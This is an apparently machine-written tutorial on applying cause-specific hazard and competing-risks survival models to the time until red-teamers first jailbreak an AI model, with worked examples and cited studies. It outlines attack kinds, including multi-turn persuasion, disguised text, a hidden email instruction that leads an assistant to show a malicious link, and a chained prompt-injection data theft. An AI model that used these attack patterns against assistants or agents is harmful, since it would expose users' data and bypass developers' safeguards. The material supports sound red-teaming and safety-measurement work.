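# Cause-specific hazard models for the time to first discovered failure in AI red-teaming

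## Red-teaming, time to first failure and censoring

A cause-specific hazard model is a statistical model of how quickly one kind of event happens when another kind could happen first. It belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. Medical statisticians fit such models to data on patients who may die of cancer but could die of a heart attack first. AI red-teaming has the same structure because testers attack an AI model in several ways and often stop at the first attack that works. If persuasion works first, they don't learn how long a different attack would have taken.

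Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail in order to learn where it is weak. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects that the term has come to cover all kinds of AI testing, when red-teaming is only one phase of a broader process. The narrow sense is the useful one for measuring time to failure, because it involves an attacker, a target and a moment at which an attack first succeeds.

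The attacker may be a person or a program. Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, uses both. The target here is a deployed model, one that the public or paying customers already use. The basic unit is the session, in which one tester or automated attacker works on one model version under a stated budget of hours, attempts or dollars.

### Attack type and failure mode

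Each failure can be labeled by attack type and by failure mode. The attack type is the method, which may be multi-turn persuasion, which weakens the model's refusals over a conversation; disguised text, which puts a forbidden request into a code or an odd format; or prompt injection, which plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The failure mode is the bad outcome, such as help with a crime or leaked data.

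*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in describing the scheme that Microsoft's team uses, which records "technique" and "impact" as separate entries. In the paper's example, a scammer sends an email containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant that summarises the user's emails obeys it and shows the user a malicious link. The attack type is prompt injection whatever the link does, but the failure mode depends on whether the link, for example, steals data or installs malware.

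Different attacks can also lead to the same outcome, and some work better than others. When the same team tested a model that takes both images and text, the model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers overlaid the instructions on an image.

The "cause" in a cause-specific model can be either the type of attack or the category of harm, depending on the question. A developer deciding which defence to build next wants to know which attack types work soonest. An official worried about biological weapons cares about that one failure mode and hardly at all about the attack method. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) has data that an analyst could sort either way, since it ran four families of automated attack against 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories of harm. Sorted by attack family, the successes came mostly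 from attacks that adapt to the model's replies, while fixed disguises almost never worked. Sorting by harm category can give contrasts just as large. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts the time to break a model at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Analysts therefore have to choose how to split failures by cause before they look at the data, because afterwards they can pick whichever split looks more striking. They also need rules for assigning attacks to categories, because real attacks often combine techniques. In one Microsoft operation, the testers used prompt injections in a little-used language to find a system's internal functions, used a second injection to generate a script that called them, and then ran the script to extract private data. Analysts have to decide in advance whether such an attack counts as prompt injection, disguised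 text or a type of its own.

### What a success rate leaves out

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack succeeds within a fixed budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because researchers normally measure the share of attack goals they achieve and may make many attempts at each goal.

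Suppose a red-teamer tries the same forbidden request up to ten times on each of two models. Model A complies on the first attempt and model B on the tenth. The attack success rate is 100% for both models at a budget of ten attempts, but at a budget of nine it is 100% for A and zero for B. The rates at both budgets are correct, but a reader who sees only the rate at ten would call the models equally safe, although B took ten times as many attempts.

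The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took 10 minutes of expert time and used a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Once found, the two attacks performed about equally well. Since AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, the success rate on that measure would be 100% for every system, and the systems would differ only in the effort required.

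Conversely, a careless comparison can make a difference in budget look like a difference in attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the same Llama 2 model. One method scored 0.89 and the other 0.31, but the first could draw on 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

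The arithmetic behind their complaint is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time. In one experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues asked a smaller Llama 2 model each of 160 supposedly harmful questions fifty times, at a setting that makes its replies more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the questions. An earlier study had reported 31% for single attempts with the same questions and model. Neither figure involved a clever attack, but the two studies used different judges of success, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole gap.

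### Survival, hazard and censoring

Survival analysis keeps the timing. Let T be the time from the start of a session to its first failure. The survival function is the probability that no failure has happened by time t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

The survival curve starts at 1 and never rises. In the example above, model A's curve drops to zero at the first attempt and model B's stays at 1 until the tenth.

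The hazard is the rate of failure at a given time among sessions that have not yet failed. When time comes in whole steps, such as attempts, it is a conditional probability:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

In continuous time, the hazard is a rate, such as failures per hour. It is calculated only over sessions that have not yet failed. Suppose 100 sessions begin, 90 fail in the first hour and 5 more fail in the second. Although far fewer sessions fail in the second hour, the hazard for that hour is 5 out of 10, or 50%, because only 10 sessions were left. The repeated-attempt formula is the special case in which the hazard is p at every attempt, so the probability of no failure in K attempts is (1 − p)^K.

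In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) apply these definitions to red-teaming. They object that a success rate "ignores the cost of the attack", and they treat the number of strategies an automated attacker tries before its first jailbreak as the survival time. For each budget from one strategy to the maximum, they take the probability that a jailbreak has already happened, then add up these probabilities. The sum is 10 for a model that is always jailbroken on the first of ten strategies and 1 for a model that is always jailbroken on the tenth, although both have a success rate of 100% at ten strategies.

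Time to first failure need not be measured in hours. Talokar and colleagues count strategies, AISI counts expert working time, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counts dollars. The choice of unit can change how robust a model looks, because a program may send thousands of prompts in the hour that a person spends on one conversation.

A session that ends without a failure is right-censored, meaning that observation ends before the event and the analyst knows only a lower limit on its time. The same problem arose when FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in four leading models. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was about $58. The testers found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives their cost only as more than $14,000. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues,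 2026), explains that this is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding such a jailbreak, if one exists. Treating $14,000 as the actual cost would understate how robust the two models are, and leaving them out of an average would discard the best-defended half of the sample.

The standard way to estimate a survival function from such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It needs only a modest record of each session. Here is a minimal log for an invented model, with a budget of five hours per session and attack type as the cause:

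| Session | Model version | Start | End | First failure | Attack type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v1 | 09:00 | 10:00 | 10:00 | Disguised text |
| 2 | v1 | 09:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 | Multi-turn persuasion |
| 3 | v1 | 09:30 | 12:30 | None | – |
| 4 | v1 | 10:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 | Prompt injection |
| 5 | v1 | 10:00 | 15:00 | None | – |

Session 3 ended early because the tester had to leave, and session 5 used up its budget. Both are right-censored, at three and five hours.

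The estimator works through the failure times in order. At each one it takes the share of sessions still running that did not fail, and multiplies the shares together:

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), taken over all failure times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of sessions that fail at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still under observation and unfailed just before it. For the log above:

- Hour 1: 1 − 1/5 = 0.80
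- Hour 2: 0.80 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.60
- Hour 4: 0.60 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.30

Each fraction dᵢ/nᵢ estimates the hazard at that moment. The survival estimate does not drop when session 3 ends at hour 3, but one fewer session is then running, so the last denominator is 2. The estimated chance of lasting beyond four hours is 30%. Counting the sessions without a recorded failure would give two out of five, or 40%, which assumes that session 3 would also have lasted beyond four hours. Dropping session 3 would give one out of four, or 25%, and discard three hours of testing without a recorded failure. The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes independent censoring, which means that sessions that leave early have the same later risk as comparable sessions that stay.

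The log also has to identify the model version, because developers repair what red-teamers find, and a time measured across a repair covers two different targets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes rounds of internal and external jailbreak testing, repairs, and repeat tests to check that earlier jailbreaks no longer work. The log needs separate entries for the first failure and the end of the session. These coincide when a failure stops the work, but some teams carry on. Few of these details can be recovered later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their paper because the existing logs were too coarse to reanalyse.

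### The session that stopped at hour 2

Session 2 stopped after two hours, when a persuasion attack worked. What does it tell anyone about when prompt injection would have worked?

Session 2 gives only a lower limit on the time to a successful prompt injection, which had not happened by hour 2. It might have happened five minutes later, or never. Even the lower limit may tell us little, since a tester who spent both hours on persuasion never tried prompt injection. The record resembles that of session 3, which also ended before any prompt injection had worked. But session 3 ended because a tester had to leave, which has nothing to do with the model, whereas session 2 ended because another attack had succeeded, and a model vulnerable to one attack may well be more vulnerable to others.

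The gap matters to a developer who repairs the persuasion weakness and wants to know how soon the next attacker will succeed. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar problem even within a single family of attacks, where the most successful setting failed on prompts where other settings succeeded. A developer who guards only against the reported setting remains vulnerable to attacks on those prompts.

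There are four ways to handle session 2. First, the analyst can pool the attack types, record a failure at hour 2, and estimate only how long the model lasts against everything the testers tried. Second, the analyst can treat the types as competing risks, estimating the rate at which each one produces the first failure (its cause-specific hazard) and the probability that it has done so by a given time (its cumulative incidence). Third, the analyst can treat the persuasion success as censoring the search for prompt injection at hour 2, and try to estimate when prompt injection would succeed if no other discovery could end the search. Fourth, the testers can continue after hour 2 and record when prompt injection succeeds.

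## Treating all failures as one event

The simplest way to handle session 2 is to record a failure at hour 2 and ignore what caused it. The Kaplan–Meier estimate from the five-session log did this, since it didn't use the last column of the table. Most researchers who have applied survival analysis to attacks on AI models do the same. For each target, they measure the time to the first success of any kind.

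Pooling is reasonable because an attacker who wants a forbidden answer doesn't care which method gets it. A developer who asks how long the model will last against someone free to try anything needs the time to the first success of any type. In session 2, that time is fully observed at two hours, and nobody has to guess when prompt injection would have worked. Pooling also removes the need to classify attacks that combine several techniques. It keeps small samples together, too. A well-defended model may fail only a handful of times, and splitting those failures by type leaves one or two in each group.

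Censoring becomes easy too, provided that every session runs until its first failure or until the same fixed budget. The iterative jailbreaks measured in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) follow this rule. Suppose 100 sessions begin, 20 fail on the first attempt and 8 on the second. The Kaplan–Meier estimate after two attempts is

(1 − 20/100) × (1 − 8/80) = 0.72

which is simply the share of sessions that have not failed. The estimate needs no assumption about sessions that left early, because none did. A common budget also prevents the unfair comparisons that *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns about, in which one attack beats another only because it had more tries.

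### Ten strategies per request

Talokar and colleagues offer the most developed version of this approach. Their automated red-teaming system, STING, tests agents, which are models that use software tools such as web search or file storage. The harmful requests come from AgentHarm, a public test set of 44 tasks, each worded in four ways, for a total of 176 prompts.

For each instance, STING uses one model to write a strategy that divides the task into phases and a second model to carry it out in conversation with the target. Two automated judges check every reply, one for refusals and the other for completion of the current phase. An attempt counts as a jailbreak only if the target completes every phase. STING tries up to ten strategies per instance, with up to ten turns each, and stops at the first jailbreak. An instance with no jailbreak after ten strategies is right-censored at ten.

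The results take the form of a discovery curve, which is the survival curve turned upside down:

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s) = 1 − Pr(S > s)

Here S is the number of the first strategy that works. The sum of this curve is the score described earlier, which Talokar and colleagues call restricted mean jailbreak discovery. It is an average over instances, where an instance that breaks on strategy k counts as 11 − k and one that never breaks counts as zero. Medical statisticians use the area under the same kind of curve to measure the average time patients lose to death within a fixed follow-up period.

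A single score makes it easy to rank models, but very different curves can produce the same score. A model that always breaks on the sixth strategy scores 5 and has an attack success rate of 100%. A model that breaks on the first strategy for half of the requests and never breaks on the other half also scores 5, but its attack success rate is 50%. Papers that report the score should therefore report the curve too.

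Talokar and colleagues tested five models from 2025 in English, and the curves showed a clear ranking. Qwen3-Next was the easiest to jailbreak, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was the same at every number of strategies, so it didn't depend on the choice of budget. One limitation is that time is measured in strategies rather than turns, so a strategy that works on its second turn counts the same as one that works on its tenth.

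### Comparing languages with the Cox model

Talokar and colleagues also wanted to know whether agents are easier to jailbreak in some languages than in others. For this they used the Cox proportional hazards model, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972. It assumes that a characteristic of the session multiplies the hazard by a constant:

h(s | x) = h₀(s) × exp(βx)

The baseline hazard h₀(s) can take any shape. If x is 1 for Telugu and 0 for English, then exp(β) is the hazard ratio for Telugu relative to English. A ratio of 0.5 means that, after the same number of unsuccessful strategies, the next strategy is half as likely to work in Telugu as in English.

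Some harmful requests are much easier to get through than others, and this could swamp any effect of language. The researchers therefore stratified the model by request, giving each request its own baseline hazard and comparing languages only within it. To see how the estimate works, take one request attacked in both languages. Both sessions have withstood two strategies, and then exactly one of them fails on the third. If r is the hazard ratio for Telugu, the probability that the English session was the one to fail is

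h₀ / (h₀ + r·h₀) = 1 / (1 + r)

The baseline cancels, so the analyst doesn't need to know how hard each request was. The analyst multiplies these probabilities over all observed failures and picks the r that makes the product largest. If the first failure is in English for 60 requests and in Telugu for 30, the estimate is 30/60, or 0.5. Requests with no failure in either language don't affect the estimate.

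On Qwen3-Next, the 95% confidence interval was 0.44 to 0.74 for Telugu and 0.62 to 0.98 for Hindi. On Gemini 3 Flash, the intervals for French, Ukrainian and Urdu were all above 1, the highest being 1.18 to 2.08 for Urdu. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. Five of the 18 intervals excluded 1, whereas chance alone would produce about one such interval. Several of the five only narrowly excluded 1, but the Telugu result is hard to attribute to chance.

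Qwen3-Next's low hazard ratio in Telugu may partly reflect mistakes in using tools rather than greater caution. Talokar and colleagues found in the transcripts that the agent often tried to carry out the harmful task but used its tools imperfectly, so the output did not do what the request required and STING recorded no jailbreak. The model wasn't generally much worse at using tools in Telugu, since it scored 76 on harmless tasks, against 79 in English. But if this reading of the transcripts is right, a more capable successor could make fewer of these mistakes, and so produce more recorded jailbreaks, without becoming any more willing to help with crime.

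Jailbreaks also include different kinds of failure. When the prompts named the tools, GPT-5.1's score for carrying out harmful tasks rose from 31 to 37, but its jailbreak rate fell from 50% to 39%. The margin of error on each jailbreak rate is about ten points, so the fall could be noise. Another explanation, from Talokar and colleagues, is that some models complete a phase from their own knowledge without using a tool. In that case, an agent that explains how to do something harmful and an agent that does it count as the same event.

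### Bounds for very rare failures

When most sessions reach the budget without a failure, the survival curve barely drops and gives little idea of when failures would occur beyond the budget. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, address this problem for a single prompt sent repeatedly. They define time to unsafe sampling as the number of replies a model generates before one is unsafe. If each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, ten replies to a prompt will almost certainly all be safe.

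The researchers calculate a lower bound on the time to the first unsafe reply, rather than estimating the time itself. The bound is a number of replies for each prompt, and it is meant to hold for 90% of new prompts, with the first unsafe reply coming no sooner. If a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe reply each time, the ideal bound would be about 105,000 replies, because the chance of seeing no unsafe reply in that many is (1 − 0.000001)^105,000, or roughly 0.90.

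The method has three steps:

1. The researchers sample 500 replies to each of many training prompts and train a model to predict how soon an unsafe reply will come.
2. They check the predictions on other prompts. Running all of these up to the predicted time would be too expensive, so a weighted coin toss decides whether to run each prompt up to a preset limit or skip it. If a prompt had a one-in-four chance of running, its result counts four times, to make up for similar prompts that the researchers skipped.
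3. They adjust the bounds until the estimated share of prompts that fail too early is at most 10%.

The coin tosses happen before the model's first reply, so the censoring is independent by design. Independence would no longer be guaranteed if a tester stopped sampling early whenever the replies looked worrying.

Davidov and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, using about 30 million of its replies to the opening halves of sentences. An automated classifier labeled the toxic replies. Their bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget they tested, while a simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

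*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) adapts the idea to tasks that arrive one at a time and calculates upper bounds on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed. Its experiments cover useful tasks such as fixing software, but it proposes using the same bounds for the number of steps before an agent behaves unsafely. It takes its definition of time to success partly from *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026), which is about dividing a budget dynamically among multi-turn tests.

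These methods are the best argument for treating all failures as one event, since they give a usable guarantee even when failures are too rare to sort by type. But the guarantee holds only on average. For example, if the bounds hold for every prompt in a group that makes up 80% of the total, and for only half of the remaining prompts, they still hold for 90% overall. Davidov and colleagues warn that the 90% rate may not hold among prompts selected for their especially high bounds. They define unsafe replies to include toxic language, leaks of private information and defamatory deepfakes, but their experiment measured only toxicity. A developer who applied the method to all three could meet the 90% target while the bounds for leaks were badly wrong.

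### Two models with similar curves

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, ran a simpler experiment that makes the cost of pooling easier to see. Topol sent each of 60 harmful prompts to three small models, repeating it word for word up to ten times. Every try began a fresh conversation, and the tries stopped at the first jailbreak. The prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with 20 in each of three categories. The number of prompts that produced a jailbreak within ten tries was:

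| Model | Misinformation | Illegal activities | General harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 60 (7%) |

Topol compared the pooled curves with the log-rank test, which compares each model's failures at each try with the number expected if the curves were the same. Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than the other two, but Llama and Qwen did not differ significantly (p = 0.48). Yet most of Llama's failures were in general harm, while most of Qwen's were in misinformation. A developer who saw only the pooled result would have no reason to treat the two models differently.

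The counts are too small to show that the two models have different weaknesses. Topol reports a p-value of 0.037 for the difference between them in general harm, but this was one of nine comparisons by category, and Fisher's exact test on the counts alone (4 of 20 against 0 of 20) gives about 0.11. The recorded failures are also uncertain, because the judge was a language model whose labels differed from human labels on 17% of 749 test cases, and a single false alarm ends a prompt's run. But the judge flagged only four of Qwen's more than 560 replies, so false alarms can't have been common for that model.

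Topol's summary figures also show that pooling doesn't guarantee correct handling of censoring. The paper gives Phi-3 Mini a median time to jailbreak of two tries. But 57% of the prompts had not produced a jailbreak after five tries, and 48% had not after ten, so the median of the survival curve must lie between six and ten. The figure of two makes sense only as the median among prompts that produced a jailbreak, which leaves out nearly half the sample.

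Each prompt has its own clock and its own ten tries, so the three categories aren't competing risks. A jailbreak on a misinformation prompt doesn't stop Topol from continuing with the prompts about illegal activities. Topol can therefore draw a separate curve for each category without assuming anything about how the categories are related. The paper lists competing risks between attack types as future work. Phi-3 Mini's hazard also fell over successive tries, which can happen simply because the weakest prompts fail first and drop out.

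### Sessions that can fail in several ways

A competing-risks model needs sessions in which any of several failures could come first. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) comes closer to this. Nine models answered a factual question correctly and then received up to eight follow-up messages meant to change their answer, including misleading claims, emotional appeals and appeals to expert opinion. The event was the first wrong answer, and the data covered 36,951 turns. Giving a wrong answer is a different problem from helping with a crime, but the structure is similar. The wrong answer could come from sycophancy, an invented fact or a misread instruction. The study counts wrong answers from all these causes as one event, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

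For some purposes the type of failure doesn't matter. Li and colleagues turned one of their survival models into a monitor that estimates the risk of a wrong answer within the next two turns. On 140 held-out conversations, it raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of those that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the rest. A company could use such a warning to bring in a human before an error occurs, without knowing what kind of error to expect.

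Pooling causes more trouble when the aim is to explain the failures. The Cox model assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout a session. Li and colleagues found that this was false for one of their main predictors, an abrupt change of subject between one user message and the next. They think the ratio changes because pressure on the model alters the risk as the conversation goes on. The Cox models also predicted survival probabilities much less accurately, with an average squared error of about 0.34, compared with 0.18 for accelerated failure time models, which assume that a predictor stretches or shrinks the time to failure.

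Pooling could produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose a session can fail in two ways, with hazards h₁(t) and h₂(t). The pooled hazard is their sum. If a predictor multiplies the first by r₁ and the second by r₂, the pooled hazard ratio is

(r₁h₁(t) + r₂h₂(t)) / (h₁(t) + h₂(t))

This is an average of r₁ and r₂, weighted by how common each kind of failure is at time t. A defence might always halve the hazard of persuasion and not affect prompt injection. If persuasion accounts for 90% of the hazard early in a session and 10% later, the pooled ratio rises from 0.55 to 0.95. The defence would appear to wear off, although its effect on persuasion never changed. Li and colleagues' analysis can't rule this out, because it doesn't separate the kinds of wrong answer.

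The same problem affects the choice of what to repair. Suppose two hypothetical AI models both have a constant pooled hazard of 0.20 failures per hour. In model A, persuasion contributes 0.18 and prompt injection 0.02, and in model B the figures are reversed. Their survival curves are identical, with a 37% chance of lasting five hours (exp(−0.20 × 5) ≈ 0.37), and a Cox model would give a hazard ratio of 1 between them. If the developer removes the persuasion weakness from both and the hazard of prompt injection stays the same, the chance of lasting five hours rises to 90% for model A but only 41% for model B. The developer cannot predict which model the repair will help more without knowing which attacks caused the earlier failures.

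## Separate hazards for competing attack types

To predict the effect of a repair, an analyst can estimate a separate hazard for each attack type. Statisticians call such types competing risks, because once one type causes the first failure, no other type can. Putter, Fiocco and Geskus (2007), in *Tutorial in biostatistics*, trace the problem to the 18th century, when Bernoulli studied how death rates would change if smallpox disappeared. Similarly, a developer who has repaired a persuasion weakness may want to know how the rate of first failures will change.

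For each session, the analyst records the time of the first failure, T, and its type, D. In session 2, T is two hours and D is persuasion. A competing-risks analysis uses only these observed facts.

### Rates and probabilities

The cause-specific hazard of an attack type is the rate of first failure by that type among sessions with no failure of any type so far. When time comes in whole steps, the hazard of type k is

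h_k(t) = Pr(T = t, D = k | T ≥ t)

The cause-specific hazard differs from the pooled hazard only in the condition D = k. Since a first failure has exactly one type, the cause-specific hazards add up to the pooled hazard.

A session that ends in a persuasion success leaves the denominator for every attack type, including prompt injection. The hazard of prompt injection at hour 5 therefore applies only to sessions in which no attack has succeeded in the first five hours, and these may be harder to break than the average session.

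The cumulative incidence of a type is the probability that the first failure has occurred by time t and was of that type:

F_k(t) = Pr(T ≤ t, D = k) = ∫₀ᵗ S(s) h_k(s) ds

The integral adds up the small probabilities that prompt injection causes the first failure at each time s. For that to happen, the session must last until s, which has probability S(s), and then fail by prompt injection. S(s) depends on the hazards of all the attack types. If the hazard for persuasion rises, fewer sessions last long enough to fail by prompt injection, so the cumulative incidence of prompt injection falls even if its own hazard stays the same.

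The incidences of all the types and the probability of no failure always add up to 100%, because every session has either one first failure or none.

### Why the other types can be coded as censored

Standard survival software can fit these hazards. The analyst makes one copy of the log for each attack type and fits a separate model to each copy. In the prompt injection copy, only first failures caused by prompt injection count as events, and sessions that ended in any other failure are censored at the time of that failure.

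This looks like a trick that should need a strong assumption, but it follows from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under the model. A session that lasts until time x without failing contributes S(x). A session that fails by type k at time x contributes S(x) × h_k(x). The survival function can be written as

S(x) = exp(−H_P(x) − H_D(x) − H_I(x))

where H_P, H_D and H_I are the cumulative hazards of persuasion, disguised text and prompt injection, meaning each hazard added up from the start of the session to time x. Session 2, which ended in a persuasion success at hour 2, therefore contributes

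h_P(2) × exp(−H_P(2)) × exp(−H_D(2)) × exp(−H_I(2))

Prompt injection appears only in the last factor, exp(−H_I(2)). The session would have contributed the same factor if the tester had stopped testing at hour 2 without finding a failure. The likelihood for all the sessions is a product with one part for each attack type, and the analyst can maximise each part separately. *Competing risks as a multi-state model* (Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, 2002) gives the general form of this factorisation.

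This derivation does not require the attack types to be independent. Suppose that sessions in which persuasion works early are also the ones in which prompt injection would have worked early. The sessions still running at hour 5 are then unusually resistant to prompt injection, so the fitted hazard for prompt injection will be low at that hour. That rate is correct for the sessions still running, but it would be wrong as a forecast for the sessions that persuasion ended. An analyst who wants such a forecast codes the data the same way but needs a further assumption to interpret the result.

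Fitting each attack type separately still requires two conditions. Sessions that end for ordinary reasons, such as a tester leaving, must satisfy independent censoring, and the types must have no parameters in common. An analyst who assumes that a defence reduces every hazard by the same percentage therefore has to fit the types together. Putter and colleagues note that such an assumption may be necessary when one type of event is rare, which is likely for a well-defended model.

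### Ten sessions by hand

This example uses ten invented sessions, each with a budget of five hours. Persuasion ends two sessions at hour 1 and one at hour 3. Disguised text ends one at hour 2 and one at hour 4. Prompt injection ends one at hour 3. One tester leaves just after hour 2, and the last three sessions run the full five hours without a failure.

The simplest estimate assumes that each hazard is constant. The ten sessions lasted 31 hours in total, so the persuasion part of the log-likelihood is 3 log h − 31h, which is largest at h = 3/31, or about 0.097 failures per hour. The same calculation gives 2/31, or 0.065, for disguised text and 1/31, or 0.032, for prompt injection. Every denominator is the full 31 hours because any attack type could have caused the first failure at any time during those hours.

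Without the assumption of constant hazards, the standard way to estimate cumulative incidence is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. Aalen and Johansen (1978), in *An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations*, generalised the Kaplan–Meier estimator to processes that move between several states. Here every session starts in the state "no failure" and may move to one of three final states, one for each attack type. In this simple case, the estimator is a sum over the failure times:

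F̂_k(t) = ∑ Ŝ(tᵢ₋₁) × d_kᵢ / nᵢ, over all failure times tᵢ up to t

Here nᵢ is the number of sessions running just before time tᵢ, d_kᵢ is the number that then fail by type k, and Ŝ(tᵢ₋₁) is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of surviving every earlier failure time. For the ten sessions, the steps are:

| Hour | Sessions running | First failures | Survival just before | Added to cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
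| 1 | 10 | 2 persuasion | 1.000 | Persuasion: 1.000 × 2/10 = 0.200 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 disguised text | 0.800 | Disguised text: 0.800 × 1/8 = 0.100 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 persuasion, 1 prompt injection | 0.700 | Each: 0.700 × 1/6 = 0.117 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 disguised text | 0.467 | Disguised text: 0.467 × 1/4 = 0.117 |

The five-hour incidences are 0.317 for persuasion, 0.217 for disguised text and 0.117 for prompt injection. They add up to 0.65, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability of no failure is 0.35.

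The figure of 0.117 arises because one tester left early. Each of the ten sessions starts with a weight of 0.1. When the tester leaves after hour 2 without finding a failure, the estimator divides that session's weight equally among the six still running, because any of the three attack types might have ended that session later. Each of the six then has a weight of 0.1 + 0.1/6, or 0.117. If no tester had left early, the incidence of each type would be the number of sessions it ended divided by ten.

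A common mistake is to run the Kaplan–Meier estimator on each copy of the log and subtract the result from 1. For disguised text this gives 1 − (7/8 × 3/4), or 0.344. The results for all three types are:

| Attack type | Aalen–Johansen | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.317 | 0.333 |
| Disguised text | 0.217 | 0.344 |
| Prompt injection | 0.117 | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.84 |

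The total of 0.84 can't be right, because the estimated probability of any failure is 0.65. Disguised text also now ranks slightly above persuasion, even though persuasion ended more sessions.

The error arises because the Kaplan–Meier estimator redistributes the weight of every session coded as censored to the sessions still running, including the weight of those that persuasion or prompt injection had already ended. By hour 4, the session that fails by disguised text counts for 0.219, more than twice its original weight. It stands in for sessions whose first failure had already been of another type. Andersen and colleagues warn that medical researchers have often published such figures as probabilities, although the figures have "no probability interpretation" in a population where all the causes operate.

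The error can be just as large in real data. Putter and colleagues studied which came first in 329 men with HIV, AIDS or the appearance of a form of the virus with a much worse prognosis. After 13 years, one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 57% for AIDS and 50% for the new form, a total of more than 100%. The cumulative incidences were 41% and 38%.

Aalen and Johansen also proved that their estimator approaches the true probabilities as the number of observations grows, provided that whether observation continues depends only on what has already been recorded and on unrelated chance events. This condition on censoring is broad enough to let a red team stop all its sessions after the fifth failure overall. A tester who quits because of an unrecorded hunch that the model is about to fail would violate it.

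Ten sessions are still too few to estimate an attack type's share precisely. If persuasion ends three of the ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for its share runs from about 7% to 65%.

### Constant hazards over ten hours

The next example has no sampling error, because the true hazards are known. Suppose that persuasion has a constant hazard of 0.10 per hour, disguised text 0.04 and prompt injection 0.01. Each session stops at the first failure or after ten hours. The pooled hazard is 0.15, so the probability of at least one failure is 1 − exp(−0.15 × 10), or 77.7%. When hazards are constant, each type's share of this probability equals its share of the pooled hazard:

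F_k(t) = (h_k / h) × (1 − exp(−ht))

For disguised text this is 0.04/0.15 × 77.7%, or 20.7%. The next table compares the incidences with the net probabilities and with the incidences after a repair that stops persuasion from working at all:

| Attack type | Hazard per hour | Cumulative incidence | Net probability | Incidence after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 0.10 | 51.8% | 63.2% | 0% |
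| Disguised text | 0.04 | 20.7% | 33.0% | 31.5% |
| Prompt injection | 0.01 | 5.2% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Total | 0.15 | 77.7% | 105.7% | 39.3% |

The net probability is the chance that testers would find a failure from a given attack type within ten hours if no other discovery could end the session. Here it is 1 − exp(−10h_k), assuming that each hazard would stay the same without the others. Net probabilities can add up to more than 100%, as they do here, because one model can be vulnerable to both persuasion and disguised text. This calculation does not establish whether they can be estimated from sessions that stop at the first failure.

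The repair cuts the chance of any failure from 77.7% to 39.3%, but the incidence of disguised text rises by half, from 20.7% to 31.5%. The hazard of disguised text is still 0.04 per hour. Its incidence rises because more sessions now last long enough for disguised text to end them. A developer who tracked only the number of sessions ending in disguised text might wrongly conclude that the repair had damaged another defence. Testers would probably respond to the repair by moving the time they spent on persuasion to other attacks, which this calculation leaves out.

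A falling incidence can mislead in the opposite direction. If testers discover a better form of persuasion that doubles the persuasion hazard to 0.20, the ten-hour incidence of disguised text drops from 20.7% to 14.7%, even though the model has become less safe and its defence against disguised text hasn't improved.

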